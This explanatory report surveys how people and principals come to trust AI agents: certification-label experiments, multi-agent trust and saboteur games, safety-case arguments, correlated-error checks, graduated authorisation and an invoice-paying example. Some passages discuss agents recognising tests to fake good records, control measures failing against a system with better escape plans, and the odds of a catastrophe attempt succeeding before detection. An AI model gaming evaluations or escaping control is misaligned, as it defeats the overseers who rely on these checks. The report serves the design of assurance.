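Tausch and colleagues tested whether ordinary people respond to certificates and proofs. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting 100,000 euros and to choose how much of it an online bank's adviser would invest. The rest would stay in an account and lose value to inflation.

Three of the four groups had a program called FinBot as their adviser. One of these groups was told nothing about its quality. Another read that TÜV, a well-known German certification body, had certified it, and the third read that it had been proven mathematically to work correctly. The fourth group had a trained human adviser called Holger Müller. Participants decided how much to invest and then rated their trust.

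| Adviser | Participants | Mean investment | Median investment | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no label | 129 | €51,673 | €50,000 | 3.16 |
| FinBot, certified | 130 | €54,454 | €50,000 | 3.06 |
| FinBot, formally verified | 133 | €56,020 | €65,000 | 3.04 |
| Human adviser | 128 | €59,696 | €62,500 | 3.27 |

The three versions of FinBot showed no statistically significant differences in trust or in the amount invested. Tausch and colleagues see a hint of an effect in the higher sums invested with the verified version, but the evidence is weak. Individual investments varied so much (the standard deviation was about 31,000 euros) that chance alone would produce a gap of 4,300 euros between two such groups about one time in four. The trust ratings also run in the opposite direction. The clearest difference in the amount invested was between the human adviser and the three FinBots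 combined.

The labels did make people feel they understood FinBot better. On a five-point scale, this rating rose from 2.95 with no label to 3.30 with the proof. Nobody tested whether their understanding had improved.

Half the participants then read that the adviser had gained 10 per cent a year over five imaginary years, and half that it had lost 3 per cent a year. Both groups read that the market was partly responsible. Even so, trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss. On a seven-point scale of dependability, the averages were 4.91 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss.

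Tausch and colleagues consider this a problem, because luck affects an investment's result much more than it affects a proof. They are right about the news, but ignoring the label was not obviously a mistake, because a proof that FinBot respects its clients' preferences doesn't show that it will make money. And although a proof was the strongest evidence in the experiment, participants only read a bank's statement that one existed.

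The money was also imaginary, so people had little reason to study the label. Tausch and colleagues plan a second experiment with real incentives and a fuller explanation of formal verification.

### When do labels raise trust?

Other experiments with labels have had mixed results. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals on AI systems generally had no effect, but did raise trust among people who trusted the issuing institution. It is sensible for trust in a seal to depend on trust in its issuer. Participants most wanted verification, but they understood seals for formal verification least.

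De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) report stronger effects in *Beyond Black Boxes*. In three experiments, a simple "trustworthy AI" label raised both trust and people's stated intention to use a system, and a label that also listed the principles behind it worked better. The first experiment had only 128 participants, recruited through social media and direct messages, and it measured what they intended to do. Differences in how much people trusted a system to begin with might explain some of the disagreement between studies. Tausch and colleagues cite earlier research on website seals suggesting that a label helps a doubtful-looking site but adds little to one that people already trust.

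De Almeida and colleagues also found that people who had seen a labelled system trusted unlabelled ones less. This distrust is reasonable if good makers nearly always get a label. But if bad makers are more eager to get one, as seems to have happened with TRUSTe's seals, it pushes shoppers towards the worse systems.

A single word can change how people see an AI system. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for AI in cars that used either the word "trustworthy" or the word "reliable". "Trustworthy" didn't significantly change how people judged three specific situations, but it made them see the AI as more benevolent. Any maker can use the word for free, so trust based on it is unwarranted.

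Labels may also backfire. The website OwnYourAI, summarising research on certification, reports that an unreliable system disappoints people more if it has a certificate, so they lose more trust in it. Tausch and colleagues looked for a similar backlash after investment losses and found no clear sign of one.

Researchers could test whether labels produce warranted trust by giving one group labels that are right nine times in ten and another group labels that are right half the time. Both groups would use the systems with real money at stake, and the researchers would see whether only the first group learns to rely on the labels.

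### AI agents that pay to check each other

AI principals are easier to study in one respect, because researchers can erase a model's memory and run the same situation again. Chen (2026) did this in *Trust Between AI Agents*, using a survival game in which four agents need a four-part password to escape. Each agent knows one part. For the other three parts, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself.

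In each round, an agent has three options:

- pass;
- pay one of its four coins to check another part of the password;
- volunteer a complete password.

If a volunteer gives the correct password, everyone still alive goes free. If the password is wrong, the volunteer dies. If nobody volunteers, a randomly chosen agent dies. Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth followed a script, so Chen could decide when it would be wrong.

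Chen counted how often each model paid to check, and compared this with a version of the same model that kept no memory between games. Because some models are more cautious than others, comparing each model with itself isolates the effect of the teammates' track record.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks per game, reliable teammate | Change | Checks per game after one failure in the first game |
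|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

Four models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85 per cent when the scripted teammate was always right. GPT-5.4-mini cut its checking less, and Chen's main text and appendix are inconsistent on whether that drop is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed how much it checked. The counts include checks on teammates that ran on the same model, so they measure trust in the team more than in the scripted teammate.

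After a teammate failed in the first game, Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to checking about as much as it would with strangers, while Sonnet made as many checks in total as if nothing had happened. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed many more of their checks at the teammate that had failed, but Opus and Sonnet continued to spread theirs across the team.

### Are clustered failures worse?

Sonnet and Opus stayed suspicious for longer after two failures in a row than after two failures further apart. Sonnet aimed 57 per cent of its checks at the culprit after failures in games 1 and 2, compared with 24 per cent after failures in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the figures were 53 and 37 per cent. The timing changed how the models distributed their checks but barely changed the total number.

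Chen argues that an agent that only counted failures would treat clustered and spread-out failures alike, or would react more to the later failure because it is more recent. But two failures in a row can justify extra suspicion because they may mean that something has broken, perhaps through a bad update, while scattered failures look more like bad luck. Part of the gap may also come from the averaging, because Chen left out the games in which the teammate failed, and three of the nine remaining games in the spread-out version came after only one failure.

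### Constant checking

In the games with failures, agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash checked about three times as often as those running on GPT-5.1, but only 44 per cent survived, compared with 84 per cent. The checking prevented misplaced trust, but the delay caused far more deaths than the checking prevented. Fewer than 1 in 100 Gemini 2.5 Flash agents died by volunteering a wrong password, compared with about 5 in 100 for GPT-5.1, but about 56 in 100 died because nobody volunteered, compared with 11 in 100 for GPT-5.1.

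The result depends on the game's rules, which penalise every round of delay. A company that takes an extra day to verify a payment usually loses very little. Chen also compared different models rather than varying how much one model checked, so some other weakness of Gemini 2.5 Flash may explain part of its poor result. The samples were small, with five runs of each model for the reliable teammate and ten for each pattern of failures, and the puzzles were simple arithmetic. The experiment does show that more checking can make a team less safe when delay is harmful.

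### Knowing whom to distrust

An AI agent can also judge its partners correctly and then fail to use what it knows. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had five AI agents negotiate 20 projects in a row. A deal needed four of the five votes, and one agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. After each project, the agents scored how much they trusted one another and carried the scores into the next.

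The agents identified the saboteur quickly. By the fifth project in the main version, they ranked it as the least trustworthy in 82.5 to 100 per cent of assessments, depending on the model and scoring method. But the scores alone didn't significantly increase the number of deals. In every project, the four honest agents could have passed a deal without the saboteur, but they often didn't. In one case, an agent voted no because it expected two others to reject the deal anyway. One of those two accepted it, and the deal failed.

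Instructions on how to use the scores made a large difference for Grok 4.1 Fast, one of the two models that Sarker and colleagues studied most closely. In the version with fewer hard bargainers, its agents reached a deal in 45.5 per cent of projects without scores, in 35.5 to 45 per cent with scores but no instructions, and in 58 to 68.5 per cent with both.

The instructions might have helped just by encouraging agents to agree. To test this, Sarker and colleagues gave agents the same instructions with random scores, and the agents reached deals in 55.5 per cent of projects. That was not significantly better than having no scores, but it suggests that some of the gain may not come from knowing who the saboteur was. In another test, they took scores that agents had formed without instructions and gave them to agents that had instructions. The rate of deals rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points,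 although the scores were no more accurate.

Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised the saboteur more accurately than Grok with one of the scoring methods, but gained less from doing so. A principal that sends an agent to negotiate therefore has to check whether the agent acts on good information about the other parties, because having that information may not improve the result.

### The record or the answer?

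In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) found that some small models made little use of a peer's track record. Each model saw five rounds in which one peer was always right and another always wrong, then answered a new question given both peers' answers. The researchers trained the models on this task and, in the final test, swapped the peers so that the previously reliable one was wrong.

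After the swap, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on mathematics problems where the peers showed their reasoning fell only from 86.5 to 81.1 per cent. It should have fallen much further if the model had relied on the record, so the model had mostly judged the answers themselves. That was the right approach in this test, because the record pointed to the wrong peer. But when both peers were wrong, accuracy fell to 48.7 per cent, so the model was poor at rejecting a bad answer without a good one to compare it with.

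Zhou and colleagues then split the task into two steps. The model first read only the history and wrote a description of each peer's reliability, then saw the new question and answers. On programming problems where the peers gave no reasoning, this raised the accuracy of an untrained Qwen 2.5-3B from 50 to 75.7 per cent.

This seems to conflict with Sarker and colleagues' finding that an explicit score isn't enough, but the tasks differ. A model that has identified which peer is usually right can copy that peer's answer, while a negotiator that has identified the saboteur still has to work out that the other four must all vote yes.

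### How much should each kind of evidence count?

Bayes' rule gives a standard for judging these reactions. Suppose a shopper thinks it equally likely that an agent performs 99 times in 100 or 95 times in 100, and that a certifier always passes the better agent but passes the worse one 18 per cent of the time.

| What the shopper learns | Chance that it is the better agent |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.50 |
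| 20 purchases without a failure | 0.70 |
| a certificate | 0.85 |
| one failed purchase | 0.17 |

The certificate is as strong evidence as about 42 purchases without a failure, so a shopper who ignores it and relies on a few good experiences is mistaken. But reacting strongly to a single failure is justified, because failures are rare and the worse agent fails five times as often. An investment result deserves much less weight. If a good adviser loses money in 20 per cent of five-year periods and a bad one in 40 per cent, a loss lowers the chance that the adviser is good from 0.5 to 0.33, and a gain raises it only to 0.57.

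By this standard, participants in the robo-adviser experiment probably reacted too strongly to the news, but we can't say by how much because a trust rating isn't a probability. The small models in Zhou and colleagues' experiment also gave the most weight to the immediate evidence. Chen's models fit this pattern less well, since Opus and Sonnet reacted less to one recent failure than to two older ones.

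None of these experiments gave people and models the same task. Neither Chen, Sarker and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues gave a model a certificate or proof to weigh against a partner's record, so their experiments can't show whether an AI principal would ignore such evidence, as people did with FinBot. Instructions changed Grok's votes far more than a warning banner changed people's decisions, but the two are hard to compare because the banner described a fault in the chatbot, while Grok's instructions explained what to do about an unreliable partner.

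## How do the sources compare when they are combined?

A certificate raises a shopper's chance of having the better agent from 0.50 to 0.85, and 20 purchases without a failure raise it to 0.70. Together they raise it to 0.93, but only if they are separate evidence. If those 20 purchases were already part of the certifier's test, the chance stays at 0.85.

### The five sources side by side

The entries in this table describe typical cases, since methods and prices vary widely within each source.

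| | Behavioural | Structural | Reputational | Cryptographic | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement it supports | the agent did this well under these conditions | the agent can't do more than this | others examined or used the agent and approved | this record, calculation or proof is what it claims to be | somebody loses if the agent fails |
| Cost of faking it | nothing, if the agent recognises tests | finding a flaw in the barrier | cents for a rating; misleading an auditor for a certificate | stealing a key, or about $1,000 to attack a chip | little for a promise; the full sum for a deposit |
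| Who must be trusted in turn | whoever chose and ran the tests | whoever built and configured the limit | auditors or raters | key holders, chip makers, authors of the checker and specification | courts, insurers, whoever decides fault |
| Stale after a model update? | at once | only if the new model can get round the limit | at once for audits; ratings lag behind | at once for proof of which model runs; never for a proved output | when the contract or policy ends |
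| Cost to use | about 3/q clean trials to show a failure rate below q | lost usefulness | almost nothing for ratings; $300,000 or more for an audit | almost nothing for a signature; dozens of times the model's own computing for a proof of its answer | premiums, deposits, legal fees |
| Weaker as agents improve? | yes | yes | yes, where it depends on tests | little | yes, if the harm outgrows what the owner can pay |

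All five statements can be true of an agent that nobody should use. For example, a shopping agent could have a clean record, a spending cap, a certificate, valid signatures and an insured maker, even if nobody has tested it on fake shops.

*When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) separates four questions that people often treat as one: who issued a record, whether anyone has changed it, whether there is enough evidence for the decision at hand, and what the record's legal effect is. In the paper's example, a cloud provider receives an authenticated request from a customer's agent to renew a service. The provider can't see what the employee originally asked for, or whether malicious text changed the task on the way. The customer can send its own log, but the provider would then be checking the customer's request against evidence the customer supplied.

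The harsh entry on faking test results applies only to agents that recognise tests. Any other agent can get a record of 300 good purchases only by making 300 good purchases.

When a model is updated, its old test results immediately become out of date because nobody has tested the new version. Hu and Rong therefore recommend treating every major update as a period of probation. The update also changes the model's fingerprint, so the old proof of which model is running expires. This is useful because the principal can see from the new fingerprint that the old tests no longer apply. A payment cap at the bank still works after the update because it doesn't depend on which model requests the money.

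The entries in the social column hold only if a penalty reaches a person or company. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that organisations can give employees a lot of authority partly because careers, reputations and penalties restrain them, and that these don't restrain an agent in the same way.

### Which sources survive a more capable agent?

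The last row of the table matters most to developers who have to argue that a powerful system is safe. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, propose that they do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. They sort the possible arguments into four categories, and illustrate them by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond:

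- *inability*: the robber is an infant;
- *control*: the robber is in jail;
- *trustworthiness*: the robber doesn't steal;
- *deference*: the head of the security service says that the diamond is safe.

Arguments from inability and control correspond roughly to the structural source, and arguments from trustworthiness to the behavioural one. Deference resembles an audit, except that the auditor is an AI adviser. An appendix adds arguments from incentives, which belong with the social source.

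Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as AI improves. They think tests for dangerous abilities can already give strong assurance, but will stop doing so for very useful systems, because a system that could do half the mental work in a large economy would probably have some of those abilities. Control should work for longer, because the people testing the barriers know how they work and can try repeatedly to break them. It could still fail against a system whose escape plans are better than any the testers thought of. Deference could work for systems far beyond human ability, but somebody must first show that the AI adviser is honest, which raises the problems of behavioural evidence again. Clymer and colleagues based these ratings on judgement rather than measurement.

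Cryptography holds up best against more capable agents. A more capable agent is almost no better at breaking a sound signature scheme, though it may find a bug in the program that checks the signature. The false Collatz disproof of July 2026 similarly got past two proof checkers through bugs in their code.

A safety case can combine arguments. Suppose a developer will shut everything down after catching one attempt to cause a catastrophe. What matters is then the chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one:

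P(success first) = P(succeeds) / [P(succeeds) + P(caught)]

If 1 per cent of a system's attempts succeed, the developer catches 19 per cent and the rest fail unnoticed, the chance that the system succeeds before it is caught is 1/20, or 5 per cent. This assumes that attempts are independent. Clymer and colleagues warn that they aren't, because a system can learn from attempts that nobody noticed, and suggest giving it some practice before measuring its success rate.

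They also recommend that outside experts write an opposing "risk case", since people who set out to argue that a system is safe may overlook reasons why it isn't. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises the same worry about motivated reasoning, and quotes Clymer as expecting most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking among researchers.

### Three checks can be little better than one

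Suppose a company puts agents through three checks, and each check misses 10 per cent of bad agents. If the checks fail independently, 0.1 per cent of the bad agents (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) pass all three.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of bad agents defeat every check for one shared reason, such as recognising tests. For each check still to miss 10 per cent overall, it must miss about 5.3 per cent of the others. The share that passes all three is then

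0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

or about 5 per cent. That is 50 times as many, although each check on its own looks exactly as good as before.

In a marketplace where one agent in ten is bad, an agent that passes one check has a 1 in 91 chance of being bad. Three independent checks reduce this to about 1 in 9,000. With the shared weakness, three checks reduce it only to about 1 in 180, about half the risk after one check.

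Extra checks also reject more good agents. If three independent checks each wrongly reject 10 per cent of good agents, about 27 per cent will fail at least one. The survival game showed that checking has other drawbacks too, and Chen concludes from the game that compulsory maximal checking is not a safety policy.

Shared causes of failure are easy to find. Several auditors may run the same public tests or read the same misleading documents from the developer. Reviewers may be copies of one model, and one contractor may set up all the sandboxes. An agent that recognises artificial tasks can defeat the developer's tests, an outside audit and a shopper's trial purchases.

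In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much the errors of AI judges overlap. Nine models from seven companies read pairs of sentences and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 pairs with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

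If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges are worth about

k / [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

independent votes. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.5. The majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time and the best single judge 71.8 per cent. Cleverer ways of counting the votes barely helped.

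In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was also less accurate than the best single model, with 84.3 per cent of questions right compared with 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer, so voting didn't produce the right one.

Buying models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did more accurate models. Choosing more accurate models as judges may therefore make their judgements less independent.

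The same problem affects methods for making models safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compared seven such methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three relatively cheap methods, which train a model on feedback from people, from another AI or from a weaker supervisor, shared five of these weaknesses. Two others, which make AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge and adjust a model's internal activity, respectively, shared only one. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than experiments.

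A company can measure some of the overlap by running all its checks on the same set of known bad agents. Out of 1,000 such agents, three independent checks would let through about one, while checks with the shared weakness in the example would let through about 50. The result covers only the kinds of bad agent that the company thought to include.

### Which combinations help?

A test of a model and a proof of its identity work well together, because the proof shows that the model answering the customer is the one the evaluator tested.

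Limits and trials also work better together. The 80-euro cap, for example, reduced the number of clean purchases a cautious shopper needs from about 150 to 14. Inspections likewise make a maker's deposit a stronger deterrent.

Other combinations mostly repeat the same evidence. A developer's test results, a certificate based on those results and a good rating from someone who read the certificate all depend on the same tests. A valid signature adds little, because it only proves who wrote the certificate, which was probably not in doubt.

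Limits and tests don't fail entirely independently, because a more capable agent can be better at getting past both. Suppose tests fail to reveal that an agent attempts something harmful in one task in 1,000, and one attempt in 100 gets past the limits. The agent then causes harm once in 100,000 tasks. If its successor makes ten times as many attempts that the tests don't reveal, and each is ten times as likely to get past the limits, it causes harm once in 1,000 tasks. A principal who assumed that one safeguard would make up for the other would miss this hundredfold increase.

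### More evidence for bigger risks

Several proposals try to match the evidence to the stakes. They are designs that people have argued for, and most come without evidence that they prevent harm. Hu and Rong sort tasks into four tiers:

| Tier | Typical task | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | reading public information, writing drafts | a description of itself, any available credentials, read-only access |
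| T1 | small, reversible payments | signed instructions, narrow permissions, receipts, a small refundable deposit |
| T2 | actions with serious consequences | hardware attestation, proofs or several validators; a stake or insurance sized to the worst loss |
| T3 | critical or life-critical work | all the mechanisms together, with human control, hard limits and organisational liability |

The platform would block an agent from acting above its tier until it supplied the extra evidence. At T2, a good reputation may help an agent get chosen but can't replace a proof. Hu and Rong report no test of the scheme. Kohli's result suggests that several validators at T2, or the redundant agents Hu and Rong suggest for T3, may be little better than one if they run on similar models.

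Graduated authority changes what an agent may do as evidence about it accumulates. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that permissions for high-stakes work last only as long as the task, even for trusted agents. If an agent's reputation dropped suddenly, the system would cancel its permissions, including any it had passed on to other agents.

Two other proposals set the level separately for each skill. In *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a sales agent might assess potential customers on its own but only draft contract terms for a person to handle. Refunds above a threshold always need approval, however well the agent does elsewhere. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) requires evidence of competence and a person's recorded permission before an agent moves up a level, but moves the agent down automatically when its work gets worse.

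Raising authority slowly and cutting it quickly can leave a serious gap, as Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) found in one simulation in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*. They tested a rule that scores an agent on trust, stability and risk, and gives it one of six levels of authority. The agent moves up after three good scores in a row. It moves down only if its score falls by more than 0.10 in a single step, so a more gradual decline doesn't reduce its authority.

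In tests on 100 simulated histories, the rule cut the agent's authority immediately when the agent deteriorated suddenly, while a rule that also waited for three bad scores took two steps longer. When the same deterioration was gradual, the faster rule left the agent with too much authority for 15.9 to 18.9 of the 20 steps, compared with about 10 for the slower one.

If a score falls from 0.70 to 0.30 in ten steps of 0.04, no single step is large enough to trigger a cut in the agent's level, so the agent keeps level 4 although its score now supports only level 1. The designers could fix this by also comparing the score with the minimum for the agent's current level. The simulation had no real agents and attached no permissions to the levels, but the flaw follows from the rule.

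### One score or a profile?

These schemes also need a way to express how trustworthy an agent is. *AgentAudit* (2026) combines ten scores into one number out of 100. To stop good results from hiding a dangerous fault, it caps the total at 30 if security or either of two other scores is below 30. If the ten scores have equal weight and nine are perfect, an agent with 29 for security gets a total of 30, but one with 31 gets 93. From the totals alone, the second agent would look far safer.

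*Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) keeps the results separate, in a profile of how an agent performs on different qualities in realistic situations. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) also profiles the relationship between the agent and its user, recording where and how the user relies on the agent and which properties need evidence. A programmer who accepts suggestions one at a time therefore needs different evidence from a company that lets an agent repair its software, even if both use the same model.

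A profile takes longer to read, and the principal still has to decide which parts matter. The principal can usually do this when the task's gain and loss are known.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company spends 5 euros of a clerk's time on each invoice, and an agent could do the work for almost nothing. If the agent pays a fraudulent invoice, the company loses the whole amount. Under Coleman's condition, the company should trust the agent only if it fails at most once in 11 invoices of 50 euros, or about once in 100,000 invoices of 500,000 euros.

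For a 50-euro invoice, the company can base its decision on behavioural evidence. It can test the agent on 400 past invoices that include the proportion of frauds it expects to receive. If the agent handles them all correctly, then by the 3/n rule its failure rate is below 0.75 per cent, which is low enough for invoices of up to about 660 euros. For invoices of 500,000 euros, the company would need about 300,000 trials without a failure, and hardly any company has received that many invoices.

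Limits stop small mistakes from adding up. Kroehl's sample authorisation allows 20 requests an hour between 8 am and 8 pm. At 50 euros each, requests could total 12,000 euros a day, so the company also needs a daily limit. The company should keep a list of suppliers and their bank accounts where the agent can't edit it.

At 500,000 euros, the company relies on a structural limit. The bank releases the money only after a named employee approves the payment. The agent can still compare the invoice with the order and the delivery record, and it saves the same 5 euros, assuming the company would also require this approval for a payment prepared by a clerk.

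The approval helps only if the employee doesn't repeat the agent's mistake. Suppose one large invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent, usually because someone has emailed a false new bank account, and the agent misses one fraud in ten. If the employee reads only the agent's summary, the same email fools both of them, and the company pays about one fraudulent invoice in 10,000, which is ten times too often. If the employee instead phones the supplier on a number already on file, and this catches 19 of every 20 frauds that the agent missed, the rate falls to one in 200,000.

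Reputation matters mainly when the company is choosing which agent to try. Once the company has its own 400 results, strangers' ratings add little. An audit could examine how the maker protects its systems, which the company can't do itself. But even an agent that had passed three checks that share a weakness would have a 1 in 180 chance of being bad, so certificates alone can't justify letting the agent pay 500,000 euros.

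A supplier's digital signature on the invoice costs almost nothing and is worth having at either amount. It would expose the false email if the company already had the supplier's real key. It wouldn't show that the goods had arrived or that the price was right.

The company can absorb the loss of 50 euros, and a supplier that is paid twice has a reason to return the second payment if it wants to keep the customer. Insurance doesn't justify letting an agent handle the larger payment alone. If the agent failed once in 10,000 invoices, an insurer would have to charge at least 50 euros per invoice, ten times what the agent saves. The social source still contributes, because the employee could lose their job for skipping the phone call.

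When the maker updates the model, the company has to repeat its trials. For 50-euro invoices it needs only 32 clean trials, which it can run the same day. The bank will still require approval for the large invoices whatever the new model does, but the company should check whether the agent still catches nine frauds in ten. If it caught none, the phone call alone would let through one fraud in 20,000 invoices, five times the acceptable rate.
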